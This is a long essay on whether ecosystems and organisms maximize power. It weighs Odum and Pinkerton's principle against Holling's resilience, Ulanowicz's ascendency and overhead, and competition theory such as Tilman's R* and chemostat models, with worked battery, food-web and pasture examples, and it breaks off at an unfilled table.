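At maximum power this engine is 33% efficient, which is 60% of its Carnot efficiency and so exceeds Odum and Pinkerton's ceiling. Every engine that follows the Curzon–Ahlborn formula also exceeds it, because the fraction of the Carnot efficiency at maximum power is 1/(1 + √(*T*c/*T*h)), which is always more than one half.

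The ratio of the Curzon–Ahlborn efficiency to the Carnot efficiency approaches one half as the two temperatures approach each other. For small temperature differences, the formula gives half the Carnot efficiency plus an eighth of its square, plus smaller terms. Esposito, Kawai and colleagues (2010), in *Quantum-dot Carnot engine at maximum power*, calculated the efficiency of a very different engine, built around a quantum dot, a speck of material so small that it holds only a few mobile electrons. They obtained the same first two coefficients, which physicists regard as universal, but the full Curzon–Ahlborn formula appeared only in the limit of weak dissipation. Half the Carnot efficiency is therefore a good general value for heat engines driven by small temperature differences, but the details of the engine begin to matter when the differences are larger.

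This result was slow to attract attention. According to the University of British Columbia, where both authors worked, Ivan Novikov and Paul Chambadal had each derived it in 1957, but their Russian and French publications had little impact. Ahlborn recalls in *Maximum Power Efficiency* (2025) that two journals rejected the paper. The referee at the journal that accepted it found no fault with the derivation but doubted its relevance.

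Curzon and Ahlborn also reported that their formula describes the efficiency of existing engines well. This supports taking the trade-off seriously, since the Carnot efficiency alone is a poor guide to what real engines achieve. But it isn't evidence of natural selection, because engineers decide how hard to run a power station and have other reasons to value output per hour, such as the cost of building the plant.

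Living things work differently from heat engines. Hall and McWhirter point out that an organism has to stay within a narrow range of temperatures and can do little to change the temperature around it. In his Nobel lecture, the physiologist A. V. Hill described muscle fibre as working at practically constant temperature. Muscle runs on chemical energy, so the Curzon–Ahlborn formula does not apply to it directly, though there is still a trade-off between force and speed.

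### From a peak to a claim about selection

These calculations show that a peak exists, but not that a system will operate there. No law of physics will turn a 4-ohm load connected to the battery into a 1-ohm load. Predicting that systems will operate near the peak requires assuming that competition favours systems nearer the peak and has had time to move them there.

Odum and Pinkerton introduced this part as a postulate and did not derive it. In the passage reproduced in Hall and McWhirter's slides, they wrote that under the appropriate conditions, "maximum power output is the criterion for the survival of many ...". The words "appropriate" and "many" make this claim more modest than a fourth law of thermodynamics, which Boyle says Odum later wanted the principle to be. Chapman and colleagues found in 2016 that the principle still had no widely accepted theoretical derivation.

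The battery example suggests three conditions under which selection would favour maximum power. First, rivals must be able to take energy that an organism leaves unused; otherwise the more efficient organism does better. Second, the organism must be able to turn extra power into survival or offspring, which it can't do if it lacks water or nutrients. Third, it must be able to vary its load and pass the difference on. An animal defending its own winter food store might meet the last two conditions but not the first.

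Goupil, Ouerdane and colleagues (2017) detail the objection from physics in *Thermodynamics of metabolic energy conversion under muscle load*. They model muscle as a converter between a source of chemical energy and a sink, with a resistance where food energy enters. Mechanical power is zero at rest and also at exhaustion, when the body consumes all the power internally. It peaks between these extremes, where the converter's resistance matches that of its connections, as in the battery.

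Their muscle is most efficient at an effort well below the one that gives the most power. These two efforts are further apart in a better converter. A battery with a constant drain behaves similarly. If the 10-volt battery also uses 5 watts for its own upkeep, its efficiency is 45% with a 1-ohm load, 64% with a 4-ohm load and 60% with a 9-ohm load. Running more slowly reduces efficiency once upkeep takes too large a share of the energy. An animal that needs a lot of energy to stay alive therefore has a reason to be moderately quick even without rivals, though the battery in this example is still most efficient below maximum power.

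Goupil and colleagues conclude that maximum power is one possible operating condition, which depends on how the muscle connects to its surroundings, and not a fundamental principle. They point to the difference between fast and slow muscle fibres. In mice, a fast muscle of the lower leg contracts about 2.95 times as quickly as the soleus, a slow calf muscle, and uses about 3.08 times as much energy at rest. They argue that slow fibres are the obvious choice where they can do the job, because they use less energy at rest.

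This is a strong argument against treating maximum power as a law of thermodynamics, but a weaker one against the claim about selection, which could still favour animals whose muscles operate near the peak. The two kinds of fibre make a simple version of that claim hard to maintain, since the same animal has a powerful muscle and an economical one. A defender can answer that an economical calf muscle leaves more energy for growth and breeding, which raises the useful power of the whole mouse. That may be right, but then we can no longer infer much from the muscle's power about whether the mouse maximizes power.

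### Back to the leaf

Photosynthesis inspired the theory but is an awkward example of it. In the battery, a lighter load draws more energy from the source, but a leaf cannot draw more light from the sun by working faster. If 800 watts of light reach a leaf, its useful power is 800 watts multiplied by its efficiency, so the leaf with the most power is also the most efficient.

The trade-off could still operate inside the leaf. Each chemical step has to give up some energy to run forward at a reasonable speed, and a leaf that kept too much would make sugar too slowly. This would explain why efficiency falls short of 100%, but not why it is as low as a few per cent. Five successive steps at 50% each would give about 3%, but the argument gives no reason for there to be five steps, and leaves also lose energy in ways unrelated to speed. Much of the sun's infrared light, for instance, is of no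 use to them.

A plant can capture more light by growing more leaves or by shading its neighbours. Plants do compete for energy at that scale, and a plant might do well with leaves that convert light poorly but take few resources and little time to build. This resembles Odum and Pinkerton's answer, but the trade-off is now between the quality of leaves and their number, and we can't work out its best point from the pulley.

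### When energy or materials are scarce

Odum and Pinkerton did not recommend 50% efficiency for every situation. Hall and McWhirter quote them as writing that where raw materials are limited, "a higher efficiency is the best arrangement". The battery example shows how maximizing power can require higher efficiency as the energy supply gets scarcer. Suppose energy arrives at only 20 watts and is stored until a device uses it. A 1-ohm load draws 50 watts, so it can run only 40% of the time, and its useful power averages 10 watts. A 4-ohm load can run all the time and gives 16 watts. If the supply falls to 10 watts, the 9-ohm load gives the most useful power.

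This works for materials that the process uses up, such as fuel, but less well for materials that form part of the equipment. A plant that needs scarce nitrogen to build the machinery of its leaves, for example, may do best to get as much output as possible from each gram. In the battery's terms, that means running each unit at its power peak, at 50% efficiency, rather than at a higher efficiency. "Limited raw materials" could therefore favour either higher efficiency or maximum power.

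The length of the period considered has a similar effect. In 1983 Odum described the principle as maximizing "long range power". Over 20 seconds, the battery with 1,000 joules gives the most useful power with a 1-ohm load, an average of 25 watts. Over 100 seconds, with the same 1,000 joules, the 9-ohm load averages 9 watts, the 4-ohm load 8 and the 1-ohm load only 5. Lengthening the period alone therefore raises the efficiency at maximum average power from 50% to 90%.

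Odum used this longer view to explain how vegetation changes after a disturbance. At first there is unused energy, and fast-growing plants that quickly cover the ground have the advantage. Later, when little energy is left unused, he expected a diverse community that divides up the work and processes energy more efficiently. This agrees with Lotka's distinction between abundance and scarcity and is a more believable account of a forest than a fixed efficiency of 50%. It also means that an efficiency of 80% or 90% can count against the principle only if someone has first specified the energy supply and the averaging period. Odum also allowed parts of a system to specialize in storage and run above 50% efficiency if that raised the power of the whole system.

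## The case that lasting systems keep spare capacity

Some ecologists think that systems last because they keep spare capacity, not because they maximize power. Spare capacity usually reduces energy flow. For example, a food web that keeps a poor route open alongside a good one delivers less energy in an ordinary year than a web that relies on the good route alone. But bad years may determine which webs survive.

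In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) borrowed the ecologist Slobodkin's comparison of evolution to a game in which the only payoff is to stay in the game. He concluded that selection favours flexibility above efficiency or any particular reward. A population has to cope with the present change in its surroundings and still be able to respond to the next one, which may be quite different. If Holling is right, Odum and Pinkerton misidentified what selection favours, because a system running at maximum power may have no spare capacity for emergencies.

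### Two kinds of resilience

In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) distinguished two kinds of resilience. Engineering resilience is how well a system resists disturbance near its equilibrium and how quickly it returns there. Ecological resilience is the size of disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different regime, in which other processes control its behaviour.

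A marble in a bowl illustrates two kinds of resilience. Steep sides bring the marble back quickly after a nudge, which corresponds to engineering resilience. In a wide bowl, it takes a harder push to send the marble over the rim, which corresponds to ecological resilience. A bowl can have one without the other, since a teacup is steep but narrow and a soup plate is wide but shallow. Fishing or grazing may narrow the bowl year by year while the marble sits still at the bottom, so the danger goes unseen until an ordinary nudge sends the marble over the rim.

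A system can also be hard to destroy even if it never settles into a steady state. The spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars feed on fir and spruce, is usually very rare in the forests of eastern Canada. When a run of dry years coincides with plenty of mature fir, it multiplies and kills much of the fir. Holling counted six outbreaks between the early 1700s and 1973. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch. Each outbreak lets those trees recover, while young fir grows up to feed later generations of budworm. The populations swing wildly, so the forest has little engineering resilience, but the same species have persisted together for centuries.

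### Steady yields and sudden collapses

Much of Holling's evidence comes from places where people tried to take a large, steady output from nature. Between 1898 and 1940, the catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds a year. It then rose for four years before collapsing, and by the 1950s the trout had almost disappeared. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built. There were still very few lampreys, but fishermen were probably already taking as many trout as the population could replace, so a few extra deaths were enough to start the collapse. Holling thought that without the lamprey, something else would have caused it, such as a change in climate or a new competitor.

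The herring population of Lake Erie crashed in the early 1920s and did not recover when fishing eased. Holling inferred that fishing had pushed the population into a different regime, because one still in its old regime should have recovered.

His example of semi-arid grassland in eastern and southern Africa shows more clearly how spare capacity disappears. Some of the grasses have deep roots and survive drought and heavy grazing. Others turn sunlight into plant matter more efficiently but put most of their growth above ground, where it is exposed to drought and grazing. Under natural conditions, herds graze an area intensely and then move on, which regularly sets back the productive grasses and lets the hardy ones persist. Ranchers instead tend to keep a moderate number of cattle on the land all the time. This gives the productive grasses a constant advantage, and the land yields more for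 a while. But with fewer deep-rooted grasses left, a drought can turn it into shrubland.

These cases are good evidence that a high, steady yield can use up resilience without visible signs of trouble, but they are weaker evidence about natural selection. People chose the size of the catch and the herd to maximize what they could take, not the useful power of the lake or grassland. A supporter of Odum could say that an overfished lake was never a maximum-power system. Holling also conceded that his sample was biased and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered fully, mostly where species could move back in from outside.

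Holling himself looked for counterexamples and found a good one in warm-blooded animals. Birds and mammals keep their body temperature in a narrow band close to the lethal limit. They can survive internal temperatures over a range of only about 20 °C, compared with 40 °C for cold-blooded land animals, so they have less of this kind of resilience. Their metabolism also needs about ten times as much energy as that of cold-blooded animals, yet they have been very successful.

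This fits the maximum power principle fairly well, because the extra energy gives an animal speed, stamina and access to colder places. Holling agreed that these benefits outweigh the extra energy use. But he pointed out that the animals control their temperature through five overlapping mechanisms, from evaporative cooling to generating heat, none of which is very efficient by itself. A mammal can therefore have both high power and plenty of spare capacity. The two views conflict only where there is a trade-off between power and spare capacity.

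### Measuring organization and slack

Ecological resilience is hard to measure because it depends on how much disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different state, and ecologists often discover that limit only when a system passes it. In *Quantitative methods for ecological network analysis*, the theoretical ecologist Ulanowicz (2004) worked instead with the flows in a food web, which ecologists can estimate from the sizes of populations and what they eat.

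Let *T*ij be the flow from part *i* of the system to part *j*, such as the carbon that passes from grass to voles in a year. Let *O*i be everything that leaves part *i*, and *I*j everything that enters part *j*. The measures are:

- Total system throughput, *T* = Σ *T*ij, is the sum of all the flows.
- Average mutual information, AMI = Σ (*T*ij/*T*) × log₂[*T*ij*T*/(*O*i*I*j)], is how much knowing where a unit of flow started tells us, on average, about where it will arrive. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely destinations.
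- Ascendency, *A* = *T* × AMI, is the organized part of the flow.
- Capacity, *C* = −Σ *T*ij log₂(*T*ij/*T*), is the upper limit on ascendency for a given set of flows.
- Overhead, *C* − *A*, is the part of the capacity left in redundant or unconstrained pathways.

*T* counts the same energy again at each transfer, from grass to vole and from vole to owl, so it is not quite the same as energy flux.

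Ulanowicz described *T* as the activity, or power, of the system. Ascendency in this sense refines Lotka's idea, because it can rise when more energy flows or when the same amount follows more definite routes.

In a hypothetical pond, plants, animals and bacteria pass nitrogen to one another. The example uses nitrogen rather than energy because some energy turns to heat at every step and cannot be recycled. In one version of the pond, 30 grams of nitrogen a day pass from plants to animals, 30 from animals to bacteria and 30 from bacteria back to plants. In the other, each group sends 15 grams a day to each of the other two.

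| Network | Flows | *T* | AMI (bits) | *A* | *C* | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 3 of 30 | 90 | 1.58 | 143 | 143 | 0 |
| All parts linked | 6 of 15 | 90 | 0.58 | 53 | 233 | 180 |

In the loop, every term in the AMI formula contains log₂(30 × 90/(30 × 30)) = log₂ 3, or about 1.58. If we know that a gram of nitrogen left the plants, we know exactly where it went. In the linked network, the logarithm is log₂(15 × 90/(30 × 30)), or about 0.58, because a gram leaving the plants could go to either of two places. Multiplying each figure by 90 gives that network's ascendency.

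The two ponds have the same throughput, so a principle based only on *T* would give no reason to expect one rather than the other. But they respond differently to damage. If the link from plants to animals fails, the single loop stops because the animals receive nothing to pass on. In the linked pond, plants still supply bacteria and bacteria still supply animals. Even if none of the remaining links can carry more than its original 15 grams a day, the pond can keep up to 60 of its 90 grams a day moving.

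### Loops that reinforce themselves

Ulanowicz (2006), in *Process Ecology*, attributed the rise of ascendency to loops in which each process promotes the next. His example is the bladderwort, a carnivorous water plant. Algae grow on its leaves, tiny animals eat the algae, and the plant catches many of the animals in small traps. More leaves give algae more room, more algae feed more animals, and more animals feed the plant.

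Such a loop exerts a kind of selection on its members. If the algae change so that they grow better on the leaves or feed more animals, the plant benefits and provides more surface for them. The algae receive less support if they change in the other direction. A new type of alga that contributes more to the loop can displace the old one. Changes that bring in more light or nutrients are also reinforced, so the loop draws in resources and competes with other loops that depend on them. Over time, more of the total flow goes through the most effective loops, which raises both *T* and AMI.

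This resembles Odum's account of self-reinforcing pathways and has the same limitation. Algae that feed more animals also get eaten more, so they will do well only if the extra leaf surface makes up for the loss.

Ulanowicz proposed in 1980 that ecosystems develop in ways that maximize ascendency. He later thought this too mechanical and wrote only of a "propensity" for ascendency to increase. By then he thought a healthy ecosystem also needed overhead, which gives it the freedom to adapt to new disturbances. A system with very little overhead resembles the systems Holling had called "brittle". Ulanowicz warned more generally that pursuing a single goal in living systems "almost invariably leads to a bad end".

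*Quantifying sustainability* (Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the point with part of a food web from the cypress swamps of southern Florida. Carbon passes from prawns to alligators through large fish, turtles or snakes, and the fish are the most efficient route. The example ignores all other species in the swamp.

| Routes in use | *T* | *A* | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, turtles and snakes | 102.6 | 53.9 | 121.3 |
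| Fish only | 121.8 | 100.3 | 0 |
| Turtles and snakes, after the fish disappear | 99.7 | 44.5 | 68.2 |

If the efficient route displaces the others, throughput rises by 19% and ascendency nearly doubles. But a virus that wiped out the fish would then cut off the alligators entirely. If turtles and snakes were still present and could take over most of the fish's role, throughput would fall only 3% below its original level. Ulanowicz and colleagues chose these extreme cases as illustrations and did not observe the changes. They call overhead "reserve", but stress that it is a feature of the network's structure, not a stock of stored material.

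Ulanowicz and colleagues also suggested that systems are most sustainable at an intermediate balance between ascendency and overhead. They left the exact balance to be determined from data, as they saw no reason to fix it at one half.

### How much overhead is really slack?

Ulanowicz wrote that if ascendency rises, overhead falls, but this is true only while capacity stays the same. Ascendency and overhead both double if every flow in the pond doubles, and both fall if the swamp loses its fish. The definitions therefore do not imply a trade-off between power and slack, so supporters of the slack view have to show that one exists in real systems.

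Overhead also depends on how an ecologist divides up the food web. If the plants in the single-loop pond belong to two equally common species, and we count them separately, ascendency stays at 143 but overhead rises from 0 to 60, even though the pond hasn't changed. The second species provides protection only if the same cold spell wouldn't kill both.

Holling put more weight on such differences than on the number of routes. About 35 species of birds in eastern Canada eat the larvae of insects such as the budworm. Some eat moderate amounts whether the insects are scarce or common, and others eat heavily over a narrow range of insect numbers. They also differ in habitat and in how widely they search for food. Holling compared this arrangement to an investor's diversified portfolio and contrasted it with an engineer's backup device. A second, identical pump is useful if the first wears out,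 but a flood may ruin both.

A network can also have a lot of overhead while depending on a single part. If three groups of organisms each send 15 grams of nitrogen a day to bacteria and get 15 back, throughput is again 90 and overhead is about 143, but the whole exchange stops if the bacteria die. Some concentration of flow is normal. Borrett (2012), in *Throughflow centrality is a global indicator of the functional importance of species*, examined 45 ecosystem models and found that four or fewer parts accounted for half of the flow through each system. Nearly all of these dominant parts were plants and other primary producers, dead organic matter or bacteria. The danger may be smaller than these results suggest, since a single part labelled "bacteria" can represent many species.

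Overhead is therefore a useful sign that alternative routes exist, but it does not measure ecological resilience. It is calculated from the flows at one time, so it does not show how much the remaining routes could expand or how close the system is to shifting into another regime.

### The reply from storage and pulses

Odum's supporters can accept all of this and argue that storage, diversity and idle periods are useful because they raise power over the long run. Odum spoke of "long range power", and he came to doubt that a steady state was the normal end point of development. *Nature's Pulsing Paradigm* (Odum, Odum and Odum, 1995) proposed that nature more often settles into a "pulsing steady state". The paper compared tidal salt marshes, tidal freshwater marshes and freshwater wetlands that flood seasonally. Their species differ greatly, but pulses of water affect them all, and periods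 of high production often alternate with periods of rapid consumption.

A simple example with invented figures shows how pulses could raise average power. The small fish in a marsh pool grow by 10 units of energy a day, and a heron uses 20 units on each trip to the pool, however much it catches. If it came daily, it would use more energy than it caught. If it comes every five days, it catches 50 units and keeps 30, or 6 a day. If it comes every ten days, it keeps 80 units, or 8 a day. (In a real pool, the fish would grow more slowly as they became crowded.) The fish look like unused capacity on nine days out of ten, but the heron gets more energy because they build up.

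Odum applied the same idea to landscapes, arguing that areas that build up stores do more when combined with areas that use them quickly. He still supported the maximum power principle, and described the patterns he saw at every scale, including human society, as consistent with the hypothesis that self-organization develops maximum power (Odum, 1996).

The heron example shows that the argument can work. But to find out whether pulsing raises power, we would have to compare a wetland in which growth and consumption alternate with a similar one where the water flows steadily.

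Diversity can also raise average power. Suppose the fish in the Florida food web fail completely in some years and recover by the next, with throughput as a rough proxy for power. The fish-only network carries 121.8 units in a good year and nothing in a bad one, while the network with all three routes carries 102.6 in a good year and 99.7 in a bad one. The network with three routes therefore has the higher average if the fish fail often enough.

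| How often the fish fail | Fish only (average) | All three routes (average) |
|---|---|---|
| One year in 20 | 115.7 | 102.5 |
| One year in 6 | 101.5 | 102.1 |
| One year in 4 | 91.4 | 101.9 |

If the fish fail one year in four, keeping the turtles and snakes gives a higher average throughput. A supporter of maximum power could therefore predict the diverse network as confidently as Holling would.

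### Which period counts?

If we count every reserve as useful because it helps the system survive, the two views agree by definition, and no observation could separate them. Testing one against the other requires a measure of power that does not depend on knowing which systems survived, such as net photosynthesis for a forest, and an agreed period over which to average it. The clause about constraints creates a similar difficulty.

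The period over which power is averaged can decide which system ranks higher. Over a single good year, almost all spare capacity looks like waste. Suppose the fish-only network runs for 50 years and then collapses for good, while the diverse network carries about 102 units a year indefinitely. The fish-only network has the higher average over the first 50 years, but the diverse network overtakes it after about 60. The fish-only network's average falls to 61 over a century and 6 over a thousand years. Over a long enough period, any system that collapses permanently has an average close to zero, so maximizing average power comes to mean avoiding collapse, which is Holling's view in different words.

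Selection acts on events in the order they happen, not on their average over a period an ecologist chooses. In the African grassland, the productive grasses gain ground in every year without drought or intense grazing. If they need 20 years to displace the hardy grasses and a severe drought comes every five, the hardy grasses will probably still be there when drought strikes. If the drought comes once a century, the hardy grasses will have disappeared long before it arrives, however valuable they would have been.

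The slack view has serious trouble explaining why systems have slack. Ulanowicz's loops push ascendency up, and he attributed the opposing tendency to decay and chance events, which create disorder whether or not it is useful. Brittle systems may well disappear more often, leaving those that happen to have more overhead, but this selection by survival works slowly if collapses are rare. The view is more plausible where disturbances, such as grazing by herds, are frequent enough to keep restoring the hardy species. Separately, growth in fluctuating conditions rewards caution, which can favour reserves within a single population.

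The most informative cases are those in which slack lowers average power even when the average includes the bad years. If the fish fail one year in four, both views predict that the diverse food web will prevail, so its success would not help us choose between them. If the fish fail one year in 20, the predictions differ, because the fish-only web has 13% more throughput over the long run and should prevail if average power decides the outcome. If webs with alternative routes regularly outlasted fish-only webs under these conditions, that would count against even the long-run version of the power principle. If the fish-only webs regularly replaced them and then persisted through repeated failures of the fish, Holling's claim that flexibility matters above all else would be wrong for those conditions.

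Such a comparison would have to include many systems, since one pair could differ by luck, and continue through several failures. In the budworm's forests, where outbreaks occur roughly every 45 years, that would take more than a century.

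## Whether competition between individuals raises the energy use of the whole

Odum and Holling compared whole systems, such as a productive food web with a less productive one. But most natural selection takes place inside these systems, among organisms that share soil, light or prey. Evolutionary biologists usually explain a trait by how many descendants it gives the individuals or genes that carry it. A grass that leaves more seedlings than its neighbours will spread through a meadow whether or not the meadow as a whole then captures more energy.

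When the two battery devices drew on one store, the fast device beat the slow one, but together they did 586 joules of work, while two slow devices would have done 800. Hall and McWhirter treat the founders' ambiguity about the level of selection as unimportant for their own discussion. But it matters a great deal if the principle is about ecosystems, because selection among individuals could lower the useful power of the whole, as the devices illustrate.

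*Using an optimality model to understand medium and long-term responses of vegetation* assumes that whole plant communities maximize some quantity, but acknowledges theoretical work in which competing plants do not use resources in the way that would be best for the community. It also cites work in which more complex interactions produce system-wide extremes of productivity or resource use, and describes the debate about selection at higher levels as still open.

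### The competitor that leaves the least

The ecologist David Tilman developed a well-tested theory of which organism wins when several need the same scarce resource. It is based on a quantity called R* (pronounced "R-star"), the level to which a species growing alone has drawn the resource down once its numbers settle. At that level, the species' growth just balances its losses.

Suppose one grass holds soil nitrate at 3 milligrams per kilogram when it grows alone, and another holds it at 2. If they grow together, the second grass is still spreading when nitrate falls to 3, and it continues to draw the nitrate down. Below 3, the first grass can no longer replace the plants it loses, so it gradually disappears. The second grass wins because it can sustain itself on less nitrate, even if it doesn't grow faster when nitrate is plentiful or make more leaf from each gram.

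In *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition*, Dybzinski and Tilman (2007) tested this over 11 years with six perennial prairie plants. They first grew each species alone to measure its R* for nitrate and the equivalent for light, I*, then grew the species in eight pairs. In six pairs, one species had both the lower R* and the lower I*, and it excluded the other. In the other two, one species needed less nitrate and its rival needed less light, and they coexisted. The losing species disappeared more slowly when the difference between rivals was smaller.

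This is strong evidence, because the predictions came from plants grown apart from their competitors. But the plots suited the theory, with even soil, dense sowing, regular water, little disturbance and few plant-eaters. Few pairs coexisted, which Dybzinski and Tilman took as a sign that other processes help maintain the diversity of natural grassland.

*Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a meta-analysis in which about 75% of tests supported the theory, and a review in which 23 of 25 studies of phytoplankton (drifting algae) strongly supported it. The paper also points out that R* can evolve, because genotypes of one species compete for the same resource and those with a lower R* should spread through the population.

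For light, this supports Lotka's argument. The species with the lowest I* leaves the least light unused, so each successive winner should capture more of the supply. The same does not follow for nitrate, which plants use as a material rather than an energy source, and a plant that can extract the last of the nitrate may still use sunlight poorly.

### What competition minimizes

Robert MacArthur found in 1969 and 1970 that competition drives some model communities to the lowest point of a mathematical function. Marsland, Cui and Mehta (2020), in *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle*, reviewed his result and extended it. In MacArthur's main model, several consumers eat foods that regrow by themselves, as grass does. For a single food, the function is

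*Q* = (*Kw*/2*r*)(*r* − Σ *c*j*N*j)² + Σ *m*j*N*j.

*N*j is the number of consumers of species *j*, *c*j the rate at which each finds food, and *m*j the food value each needs for upkeep. The food has a nutritional value *w*, grows at a rate *r* when it is scarce, and stops growing when it reaches the amount *K*. The part in brackets is the food's potential growth minus what the consumers can harvest, and the last term is their total upkeep. The number of each species changes in whichever direction lowers *Q*, so the community changes until *Q* reaches its minimum.

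MacArthur could interpret *Q* as unharvested food only in a special case. If that interpretation always held, his result would be close to Lotka's principle. Even in the special case, Marsland and colleagues found that the sum over several foods has to leave out any food that the consumers have driven to extinction. They obtained a more general interpretation by looking at the state of the environment instead of the numbers of consumers. Among the states in which no species could still increase, the community settles in the one that disturbs its food supply least. For one regrowing food, the disturbance is (*wr*/2*K*)(*K* − *R*)², where *R* is the amount of food left.

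The word "least" is easy to misread, because each successful invader increases the disturbance. A grazer that can survive on 20 units of grass will keep multiplying while there are 21, so the least disturbed state that can last has 20. If an invader can survive on 10, the limit drops to 10. An ecologist with two snapshots of a community that fits the model could tell which came later by measuring the food, because the later one would have less.

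A hypothetical pasture shows how this affects the flow of energy. Let *K* be 100 units of grass, *r* be 1 per year and *w* be 1. The grass then grows by *R*(1 − *R*/100) units a year, and at equilibrium the grazers eat exactly that much.

| Grazer | Grass left | Grass eaten per year | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Survives on 50 units | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Survives on 20 units | 20 | 16 | 32 |

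The grazer that survives on 20 units of grass excludes the one that needs 50, as the R* rule predicts. But cropped grass has fewer leaves from which to grow, so the animals now eat 16 units a year instead of 25, and competition has lowered the energy flux. The 50 units that the excluded grazer left standing were producing the next year's food, so they were not an unused surplus in Lotka's sense. Sunlight is different, since tomorrow's supply does not depend on how much the plants capture today.

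The minimization principle requires symmetry, meaning that adding some of species A must affect the growth of species B as much as adding the same amount of B affects A, after a suitable choice of units. The symmetry fails if a species releases by-products that feed others, or takes up nutrients that do not limit its own growth. Marsland and colleagues can still describe the outcome as a minimum in these cases, but only by measuring the disturbance from an adjusted supply that depends on the final populations. They checked the assumptions against experiments from the 1980s in which Karl Rothhaupt fed two algae to two species of rotifer, a microscopic animal. The assumptions held reasonably well, except when one rotifer was exposed to high concentrations of one alga.

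### Consumers that speed up the cycle

Grazers can also raise the flow of energy by returning nutrients to the soil. Loreau (1995), in *Consumers as Maximizers of Matter and Energy-Flow in Ecosystems*, used a simple general model of an ecosystem with a limited nutrient to work out when this happens. He found three conditions:

1. Nutrients must return to the soil or water sufficiently faster through consumers and decomposers than through dead plants and decomposers.
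2. The total quantity of nutrients must exceed a threshold.
3. The rate of consumption must be moderate.

The most important way grazing animals can increase plant growth is by recycling nutrients faster. Suppose a pasture holds 100 grams of nitrogen, and each gram takes five years to pass from the soil into a plant and return. The plants then take up 20 grams a year. If animals eat half of the plants' nitrogen and that half completes the cycle in one year, the average cycle takes three years and uptake rises to about 33 grams a year. Plants short of nitrogen could then grow more and capture more light. But if the animals eat so much that few plants remain, nitrogen stays in the soil longer and the gain disappears.

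Loreau judged that natural ecosystems usually meet these conditions, and that consumers as a whole therefore probably maximize the flow of matter and energy in stable ecosystems. His analysis explains well Lotka's point that life can raise energy flux by cycling the same matter faster. But these are conditions for consumers to increase the flow, which may still be below the maximum.

Loreau's conditions also apply to consumers as a group. Competition among the consumers could break the third condition, as it did in the hypothetical pasture, where the animal that grazed the grass down furthest won. An ecosystem may well meet these conditions, but something other than competition for grass would have to maintain them.

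### A fast strain and a thrifty one

In the pasture, competition lowered the energy flux. Competition can also lower useful power while leaving the flux almost unchanged. The simplest case is a chemostat, a stirred vessel into which fresh broth flows at the same rate as the mixture flows out.

Suppose the broth arrives with 100 units of sugar per litre, and 30% of the vessel's contents leave every hour. A strain of bacteria takes up sugar at a rate equal to its uptake coefficient times the sugar concentration, and it turns a fixed fraction of this sugar, its yield, into new biomass. Its growth rate is therefore uptake coefficient × yield × sugar concentration. The population holds steady when growth equals the 0.3 per hour that washes out, so

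R* = 0.3/(uptake coefficient × yield).

The table shows what two invented strains would do if each grew alone, per litre of culture.

| Strain | Uptake coefficient | Yield | Sugar left (R*) | Sugar consumed per hour | Biomass produced per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 29.94 | 14.97 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 29.96 | 5.99 |

If a few fast cells enter a culture of the thrifty strain, where the sugar level is 0.20 units, they grow at 0.40 per hour. That exceeds the loss rate of 0.30, so they multiply and reduce the sugar to 0.15 units. At that level the thrifty cells grow at only 0.225 per hour, and they wash out. Thrifty cells cannot invade a culture of the fast strain, because they grow too slowly there to replace the cells lost in the outflow.

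After the takeover, the culture consumes about 0.05% more sugar, so its energy flux has barely changed, but it produces 60% less biomass. Its useful power has fallen from about 15 units an hour to about 6. As individuals, however, the fast cells have greater useful power. When they arrive, each gram of them makes 0.40 grams of new biomass an hour, compared with 0.30 for the thrifty strain. A principle of maximum useful power would therefore predict the winner correctly if applied per gram of organism, but not if applied to the whole culture.

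Marsland and colleagues' principle fits this culture exactly, and the disturbance to the sugar supply rises by about 5.5%. They suggest that a community typically turns more of its resources into biomass when the disturbance is larger, and that asymmetric interactions may partly explain the exceptions. Here biomass falls even though the interactions between the two strains are symmetric in their sense, because the winner has a lower yield.

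The effect on output also depends on how much sugar the broth contains. With 100 units, either strain consumes nearly all of it, so the fast strain can capture almost nothing extra. With only 0.22 units, the thrifty strain would leave more than 90% unused. The fast strain would consume three and a half times as much and produce 40% more biomass despite its low yield. This again meets Lotka's condition that there be an unused surplus. Above about 0.23 units, the culture's output falls when the fast strain wins.

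High yield does help a strain compete. If the thrifty strain could raise its uptake coefficient from 3 to 5 and keep its yield, its R* would be 0.12 and it would win. So the loss of output depends on a trade-off in which cells that take up or process food faster must get less from it.

### Is there a trade-off between rate and yield?

Cells store usable energy in a molecule called ATP, which they make by breaking down food. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001) argued in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways* that organisms that live on organic food generally face a trade-off between making ATP quickly and getting a lot of it from each unit of food. When cells share a food supply, a fast, wasteful cell gains an advantage, although the population would do better if every cell were economical. They concluded from model simulations and biochemical observations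 that economical cells are in effect cooperating, and that this cooperation may evolve where cells stay near their own kind.

*Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* describes how fast-growing yeast turns part of its sugar into alcohol. The yeast would get more ATP if it burned all the sugar to carbon dioxide instead.

The trade-off has two explanations. Odum and Pinkerton's is that energy stored as ATP is no longer available to drive the reactions forward. The other is that a cell can make only a limited amount of protein, so protein it puts into respiration is not available for growth. *Public goods and metabolic strategies* (Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2016) cites measurements in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* showing that, when food is plentiful, respiration needs more protein than fermentation to supply the same energy.

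Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, removed the advantage of growing quickly. They put bacteria into tiny drops of broth suspended in oil, each starting with a single cell and its own food. After the cells had grown, the team merged the drops, mixed the cells and started new drops from the mixture. A cell that left more descendants in its own drop would found more drops in the next round, however slowly it had grown.

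The two invented strains show why this reverses the outcome. Suppose one cell of each strain starts either in a shared pool with 100 units of sugar or in its own drop with 50, and each unit of new biomass makes one cell.

| Setting | Fast cells at the end | Thrifty cells at the end |
|---|---|---|
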